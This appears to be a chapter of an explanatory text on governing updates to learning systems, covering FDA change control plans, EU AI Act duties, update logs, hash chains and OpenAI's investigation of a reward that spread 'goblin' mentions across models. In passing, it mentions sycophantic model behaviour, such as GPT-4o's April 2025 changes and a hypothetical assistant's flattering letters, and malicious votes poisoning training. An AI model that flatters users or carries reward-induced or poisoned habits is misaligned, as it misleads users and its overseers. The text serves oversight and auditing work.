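The FDA reviews a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). An important change normally requires a new submission, which works rather badly for software that manufacturers retrain. The agency proposed change plans in 2019, and Congress gave them a legal basis in 2022. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes in detail the three parts a plan should contain, and the 2025 edition keeps them. Neither edition is binding, so a manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the law.

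The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. In the 2024 edition, the FDA asks the manufacturer to list a limited number of specific changes that it can test, such as retraining on new data of the same kind or accepting images from another make of camera. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software will make the changes automatically, and whether every device will get the same version.

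The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. For each planned change, it sets the measurements, the statistical tests and the acceptance criteria, which are the results a new version must achieve. The manufacturer keeps the test data away from the people developing the model, and commits to recording any failure and withholding the change that failed. It may repeat the test if it finds that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan, but it may not keep trying until a version passes.

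The protocol also covers how users will learn about an update and how the manufacturer will monitor the device after release. The FDA asks manufacturers whether they will have criteria for returning devices to an earlier version, but it does not require a rollback plan for every device.

In the impact assessment, the manufacturer sets out the benefits and risks of the planned changes. It compares the unmodified device with versions that each include one change, then considers how the changes affect one another and what they do together. Changes can do harm in combination, as OpenAI's April 2025 changes to GPT-4o apparently did. The manufacturer writes the assessment before the changes exist, and its predictions may be wrong, so the FDA also recommends testing the planned changes together.

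Each new version has to be compared with both the original device and the latest version. Comparing it with only the latest version would allow bio-creep, in which small losses in performance add up over successive updates. Most AI devices reach the market because the FDA finds them substantially equivalent to an existing device. If that existing device has a change plan, the manufacturer of the new device must by law compare it with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. An updated version can serve as the comparison for later devices only after the FDA has cleared it in a new submission.

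### An alarm in intensive care

In one hypothetical example from the guidance, software reads a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. Under the plan, false alarms must fall by a statistically significant amount, and sensitivity to unstable episodes must stay within a fixed margin of the original device's.

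The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original version detects 90% of episodes and the margin is two percentage points. The manufacturer tests both versions on the same 2,000 episodes. The new version detects 55 that the original missed but misses 65 that it detected, so its sensitivity is half a percentage point lower. The one-sided 95% confidence limit for that loss is 1.4 points, which is within the margin, so the new version passes on sensitivity.

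If each later version loses another half point and the number of changed outcomes stays the same, the limit is a loss of 1.9 points for the second version, which just passes, and 2.4 points for the third, which fails. Each version is compared with the original, so the margin applies to the total loss across all updates.

In another scenario, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins, which the old model could not do, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this ability. The manufacturer needs a new submission, even though the change looks like an improvement, because the plan contains no method for testing it.

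A planned change can also fall outside the plan if the manufacturer doesn't carry it out as agreed. In the FDA's example of software that recommends ventilator settings, the manufacturer retrains the model as planned but cannot use the agreed reference standard, the method for deciding what the right answer is. It uses a different one, so it needs a new submission. Without this rule, a manufacturer could change the reference standard after seeing the model's results.

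Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the 2025 edition also explains when a change needs a new submission. According to the 2024 edition, deviating from the plan generally makes the device legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA may seek to seize it or obtain a court order. Changing the plan usually requires a new submission too.

Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, has already been updated in this way. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* explains that the updated version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. The researchers kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets. They also checked that the new version was not inferior to the previous one in particular groups of patients. The overall targets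 stay fixed across updates, but a group's results could still decline gradually if each version were compared only with the one before it.

### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers use these plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

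Two other counts are higher. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* lists plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. In the second quarter of 2026, 12 of 86 authorisations mentioned one, according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026). The counts cover different periods and sets of devices, so they don't show a trend. In all three counts, more than four in five devices had no plan.

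Nearly all this experience concerns models that a manufacturer retrains and tests before release. An FDA official said in November 2024 that the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device, one that keeps changing in use, according to MedTech Dive. The FDA is willing to consider plans for automatic updates, and suggests that manufacturers limit how far these updates may go. Software can check some limits by itself, such as those on replication in Alexa.

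The agency also has little experience with language models. In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that the agency did not appear to have authorised any device that used generative AI. Later that month, according to McGuireWoods, the company UpDoc announced that it had received clearance in December 2025 for software that uses language models to deal with patients.

### A change plan for an assistant

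The company behind Sorrel could write its own plan, which might allow it to retrain one adapter each month on letters that users had corrected by hand. Tests would have to rule out a drop of more than one point in each new version's score on legal dates, compared with both last month's version and the one approved in January. The new version could open no more than 12% of any type of letter with flattery. If it failed, the company would record the result and keep the old version.

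This plan would not cover using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, or letting Sorrel send letters without asking. If OpenAI had had a plan like this in April 2025, its new reward based on such ratings could have prompted a separate review.

Change plans approved in advance suit an alarm better than an assistant. An alarm has one job, and doctors can usually establish afterwards whether the patient was unstable. Sorrel writes thousands of kinds of letter, many of which have no single correct version. A plan to "write letters that users prefer" is too vague to test, and a list of specific improvements leaves out most of what the model might learn from a month of feedback. The company can still decide in advance which data and rewards it will use and how far certain behaviours may change, even if it can't predict everything the model will learn.

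A company that approves its own plan can also relax it when a deadline approaches. The FDA's plans constrain a manufacturer because it needs someone else's agreement to change them. Sorrel's company could similarly require changes to its plan to be approved by a person who isn't responsible for the release date.

### What European law requires of systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. These systems must pass a conformity assessment before they go on the market, and Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. A system that keeps learning does not need a new assessment for changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the documentation for the first one.

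Article 15 requires providers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a learning system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and Article 72 requires providers to monitor performance after sale. These event logs mainly cover the system in use, so they might show when Sorrel wrote a harmful letter but not which training data or reward led to it.

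An ordinary chat or letter-writing assistant falls outside these four articles unless its provider intends it for a high-risk use. If the company sold a version of Sorrel for ranking job applications, that version would normally count as high-risk once the duties take effect. The ordinary version would still fall outside the articles even if it drifted more than the job-application version.

### What a log needs to contain

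A useful log lets someone who was not involved reconstruct an update. For Sorrel, it would need at least these records:

| Record | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|
| Parent version, reference model and saved weights | Comparing behaviour before and after the update |
| Data batch, filter versions and rejected examples | Finding bad lessons that got in and good ones that didn't |
| Source of each example, including which model wrote it | Finding habits that one version passed to the next |
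| Reward models, their weights and each reward's separate score | Finding which reward favoured a behaviour |
| Code, training settings and random seeds | Repeating the training |
| All test results, including failed and abandoned candidates | Judging whether the released version passed by luck |
| Approver, reasons and objections | Establishing what was known at the time |
| Share of users on each version, by date, and any rollback | Matching complaints to versions |

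Failures are as important to record as passes. If the log shows only that the June version passed, a reader can't tell whether it was the first attempt or the best of 40. Objections are also worth recording, because a vague worry like the one OpenAI's testers had about GPT-4o is easily forgotten if nobody writes it down.

Repeating the training may not reproduce exactly the same model, because training involves random choices and small rounding differences between computers can grow over thousands of steps. The company should therefore keep the finished weights as well as the instructions for making them. This takes little storage if each update changes only a small adapter.

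The FDA's traceability table links every planned change to the methods for handling its data and for retraining, testing and releasing the model. Sorrel's company could keep a similar table and add the actual results to each row, so an investigator could follow one change from proposal to release.

### What a hash chain proves

Someone who approved a bad update might be tempted to edit the log. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A hash function turns a record of any length into a short string, and changing even one character of the record produces a completely different string. Finding another record with the same hash is practically impossible with a good function. In a chain, each hash also covers the one before it:

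$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i).$$

Here $r_i$ is the latest record, $H$ is the hash function and $h_{i-1}$ is the previous record's hash. If someone changes Sorrel's March result from "fail" to "pass", the March hash no longer matches the record, and recomputing it would change the hashes for April and every later month.

If the company holds the only copy, however, it can change a record and recalculate the whole chain in moments. To avoid suspicion of this, it can send the latest hash to an outside organisation each month. The outsider learns nothing about the contents but can later check whether anyone has since changed the records made up to that date.

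A log with a valid chain can still be false or incomplete. An engineer could write "pass" for a test that failed, or run ten tests and record one, and the chain would still be valid. The company can make omissions harder by requiring an entry before each test starts, so that a missing result leaves a visible gap. Engineers could still run unrecorded tests on another computer. An auditor who wanted stronger evidence would have to control the test set and run the tests.

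### How OpenAI traced its models' goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation that depended on such records. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar. Staff checked its verbal habits and found that the word "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's replies and "gremlin" 52% more common. They did not consider this especially alarming. Mentions rose much further with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again.

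The habit was concentrated in replies to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which was instructed to use playful language. These replies made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. That is about 78 times as many mentions per reply as in the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training replies that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same task that did not. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the replies with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Engineers could find this pattern only because they had the replies and could examine each reward separately.

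The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but as mentions rose during training with those instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI also found many examples containing the words in the data for GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning. When a company trains a model on replies from earlier models, a habit can pass to a version that never received the original reward.

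The evidence for the explanation is good but not conclusive. Comparing replies to the same task rules out differences in subject, but replies with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness. OpenAI does not report retraining a model without the reward to see whether the goblins disappeared. It also does not say how large the scoring advantage was.

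In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause. It mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions.

Rolling back one model would not have removed its replies from the training data. A log that records which version wrote each example would let engineers find and review those replies. Word filters are less precise. OpenAI found that mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

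The reward in this case came from OpenAI's own personality training, not from user reactions, but the investigation would work in much the same way for a reward based on hearts or thumbs.

### Finding one change among sixteen

Sometimes the records point to several possible causes, and engineers must retrain the model to find the right one. Suppose Sorrel's June update combined 16 changes, and the new version makes sarcastic remarks. The engineers return to the May version and retrain it with only eight of the changes. If the sarcasm appears, they next test four of those eight, and otherwise they test four of the other eight. Each round halves the list, so one change is left after four rounds.

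Each round needs a reliable test. If each test has a 95% chance of giving the right answer, independently of the others, the chance that all four tests are right is about 81%. Detecting a habit that appears in only a few letters may take thousands of test letters per round.

This method fails if the sarcasm appears only when changes 3 and 12 are both present. The first eight changes alone do not produce it, so the engineers conclude that the cause lies among the other eight, but those alone do not produce it either.

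A different search can find the pair. The engineers put the changes in order and look for the shortest list, starting from the first change, that produces sarcasm. They try the first 8 changes, then the first 12, the first 10 and the first 11. Only the first 12 produce sarcasm, so change 12 must be part of the cause. They keep it and search the 11 earlier changes in the same way, which takes up to four more rounds and leads to change 3. This search takes at most eight retrainings instead of four, but it can still go wrong if another change hides the sarcasm.

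### Why single examples are harder to identify

Engineers can trace a habit to a reward more easily than to one user's reaction. Suppose 300 similar votes raise the share of flattering letters from 10% to 14%, an average of about 0.013 percentage points per vote. If engineers remove one vote, retrain and test 10,000 letters, chance alone can move the measured rate by about 0.7 points either way, so they could not detect the effect of any single vote.

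Engineers can estimate an example's effect without retraining. If one training step of size $\eta$ makes response $y_i$ more probable, it changes the log-probability of a sarcastic response $y_s$ by approximately

$$\eta\,\nabla\log\pi(y_s)\cdot\nabla\log\pi(y_i).$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning from $y_i$ also encourages sarcasm. The estimate holds only for a small step at one moment in training. Later steps may strengthen or undo the effect, so engineers can use high values to choose which examples to inspect, but a high value does not prove that an example caused the habit.

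Retraining without a whole group of related votes gives clearer results than removing a single vote. It would probably have exposed the malicious votes in Hillel and colleagues' experiment, since they all concerned one subject. A single example may matter more when a model learns from very few, as Kongsilp's did on the first night.

### Deleting data without losing the history

A complete log can conflict with users' privacy. A person may ask Sorrel's company to delete a letter containing medical details, and European law gives people a right to have personal data erased in many circumstances. But the engineers need that letter to repeat the training exactly. Medical device manufacturers have a related problem, because the quality rules cited in the FDA's 2024 guidance required them to keep records for a device's expected life, with a minimum of two years.

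The company can store users' letters separately and put only their hashes in the log, so that the chain remains valid if it deletes a letter. A plain hash of something short, such as a name, can still reveal it, because anyone can hash likely names and look for a match. The company should add a long random number to each item before hashing it, and delete that number with the item.

After the deletion, the log still shows that the example existed, which batch it belonged to and which filters it passed, but nobody can read the example or repeat the exact training. If engineers retrain without it and the sarcasm disappears, the deleted letter may have been the cause, or the new run may have turned out differently by chance.

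As with Alexa's recordings, deleting the letter does not remove what the model learned from it, and every later version built from that update may retain it too. The company could keep summaries that contain no personal details, such as the number of complaints about tone in each batch. These would help with a widespread problem but not with one caused by a few unusual letters.

### What outsiders can check

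FDA change plans are partly public. Of the 43 plans Dabek and colleagues studied, 90% had a publicly reported list of modifications and 83% had a protocol. Only 72% had all four elements the researchers looked for, which were the three parts of the plan and a way of notifying users. Eglovitch reports that among devices with a notification plan, 70% used changes to labels or instructions and only 18% used release notes.

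Outsiders can learn from these documents what a manufacturer intended to do, but not whether each update passed. The manufacturer keeps the detailed results in its own records, and even the FDA does not review each planned update before release. If the manufacturer later makes a new submission, it should summarise the updates so far, but the agency does not intend to judge again whether they were adequate. This saves work for both sides, but the evidence for an individual update then depends heavily on the manufacturer's honesty and record-keeping.

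Outsiders usually see less of how a chat assistant changes. They can compare how successive versions answer the same prompts, counting flattering replies, refusals or mentions of goblins, if the company keeps the old versions available or someone saved their answers. This can show that behaviour changed, but not which reward was responsible, how many candidate versions failed or whether a tester objected. OpenAI's account of the goblins gives some of these details, but outsiders had to wait until the company chose to publish it, and they can't check its analysis without the training data.

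An auditor with access to Sorrel's log, old versions and test system could pick an update at random, rerun its tests and compare the results with the log. To check why behaviour changed, the auditor would also need the training data and enough computing power to retrain Sorrel. The company might reasonably refuse to hand over users' letters, but it could run the auditor's experiments on its own servers and return only the results. The auditor would then need to confirm that the company had run them as instructed, for example by including a change whose effect the auditor already knew.
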